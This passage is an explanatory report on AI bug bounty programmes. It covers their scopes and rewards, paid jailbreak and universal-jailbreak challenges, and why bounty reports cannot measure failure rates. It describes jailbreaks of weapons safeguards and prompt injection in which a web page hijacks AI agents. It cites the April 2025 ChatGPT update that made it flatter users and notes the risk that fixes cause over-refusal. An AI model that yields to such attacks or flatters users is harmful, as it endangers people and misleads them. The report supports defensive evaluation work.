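AI companies avoid many of these arguments by limiting what their bounties cover. OpenAI's largest rewards are for conventional security vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for all but the least serious flaws. It also added two game-like features, a multiplier for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty programme.

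The multiplier favours reports with a reliable demonstration of the flaw. Stenberg says producing one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two", so a demonstration is no longer much evidence of effort. A reviewer can still run it to see whether the flaw is real. The loyalty tiers could discourage careless reports if reporters risk losing their tier, because a valuable account is harder to abandon.

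OpenAI runs a separate programme for harmful behaviour. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) lists harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways round account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, along with other breaches of content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward at $7,500, less than a twentieth of the maximum for a security flaw.

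Google's similar programme excludes jailbreaks, alignment problems and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum at $30,000 and says Google's security managers wanted to clear up confusion about what qualified. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products over the previous two years.

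Programmes with restricted access do pay for jailbreaks, mainly those that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions.

| Programme | What earns the top reward | Top reward | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | An exceptional critical vulnerability | $172,000 with bonuses | Security flaws only |
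| OpenAI safety bounty | A severe, reproducible flaw with suggested fixes | $7,500 | No jailbreaks |
| OpenAI biology bounty | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 | Application and secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic model-safety bounty, 2025 | A universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards | $25,000 | Invitation only |
| Google AI bounty | A security or abuse flaw in an AI product | $20,000 or $30,000 | No jailbreaks, prompt injections or alignment problems |

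The figure for Anthropic comes from Plushcap's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, a summary of the company's announcement. Anthropic also opened a public bounty on HackerOne in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*.

*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced in July that the biology programme would become permanent and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The earlier terms, in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered the full $25,000 only to the first person to get answers to all five questions with one prompt. OpenAI could choose to pay smaller amounts for partial success.

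Published results are limited. In one test of its safeguards with 183 active participants, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. That rule is clear enough for awarding a prize, but a jailbreak that gets nine answers might be nearly as dangerous. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with a demonstration version of Claude during a week-long challenge in February 2025, and that four teams shared $55,000. Some of those teams had found universal jailbreaks, and others had found near-universal or multiple ones.

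The companies have sensible reasons for narrow scopes. OpenAI won't pay for jailbreak results such as rude language or easily searchable information. Google (2023) excluded problems it already knew about and harms that people could cause just as easily with other tools. Paying for every prompt that makes a chatbot say something embarrassing would probably bring in the same flood of $50 jailbreaks that the DEF CON judges had to stop.

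Bug bounties with narrow scopes give people little reason to report harm that is spread thinly over many conversations. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering caused harm through a general change in tone. OpenAI's safety bounty may pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. A user who noticed the flattery would have struggled to show either.

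Secrecy also has drawbacks, although McGregor and colleagues accept that publishing a flaw before the developer fixes it could help attackers. They also want legal protection for people who test models independently, even where a company has no reporting programme. If the only safe way to test a model is to join its developer's private bounty, the developer chooses who tests it and what they can publish.

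### Why reports can't give a failure rate

A valid bounty report proves that a flaw exists, but not how often it affects ordinary users, because reporters have no reason to submit their failed attempts. An attack that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds once in 5,000 tries may both be reported as a single convincing transcript.

The number of reports a bug bounty receives is not a reliable measure of a product's security. If OpenAI receives more reports after raising its rewards, that doesn't necessarily mean its products have become less secure. Few reports may mean that a product is safe or that hunters have stopped looking for flaws in it. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that rising rewards on HackerOne didn't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding new flaws, so hunters tended to move to newly launched programmes.

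OpenAI's safety bounty requires prompt injections to work at least 50% of the time. Reviewers need to rerun the attack, because a reporter who tries an attack that works 30% of the time has a 15% chance of seeing five or more successes in ten tries. The rule also excludes less reliable attacks that matter at scale. A malicious web page that hijacks an AI agent 5% of the time would hijack about 500 of the 10,000 agents that visited it.

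The DEF CON organisers' system logged every prompt and answer, including the failures, so reviewers could compare a report's claims with everything its author had tried. Spot checks found several claims that didn't match the data. Most bounties have no such log, since researchers work on their own computers or through ordinary accounts.

Flaws found by AI tools may be even less typical of ordinary use. Stenberg writes that these tools tend to find problems no curl user has ever met, often through combinations of settings nobody would choose. An AI attacker that tries thousands of strange prompts on a chatbot could likewise find real failures, most of them rare.

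This affects how developers can use bounty reports as training data. Suppose a developer trains a filter on 1,000 reported attacks and 1,000 harmless messages, and the filter catches 95% of attacks while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless messages. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99% of the messages it blocks are attacks. But if one real message in 10,000 is an attack, a million messages contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless ones. The filter blocks 95 of the attacks and about 10,000 of the harmless messages, so fewer than one blocked message in 100 is an attack.

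As in the contests, a few people can supply much of the data. One researcher, Harry Sintonen, earned 25 of curl's first 69 payouts.

A developer can still learn a lot from a single good report by writing variations of the attack and running each one many times to see how far the weakness extends. Testing harmless requests that look similar shows whether a fix makes the model refuse too much. But to find out how often the problem occurs in practice, the developer needs a random sample of ordinary conversations.
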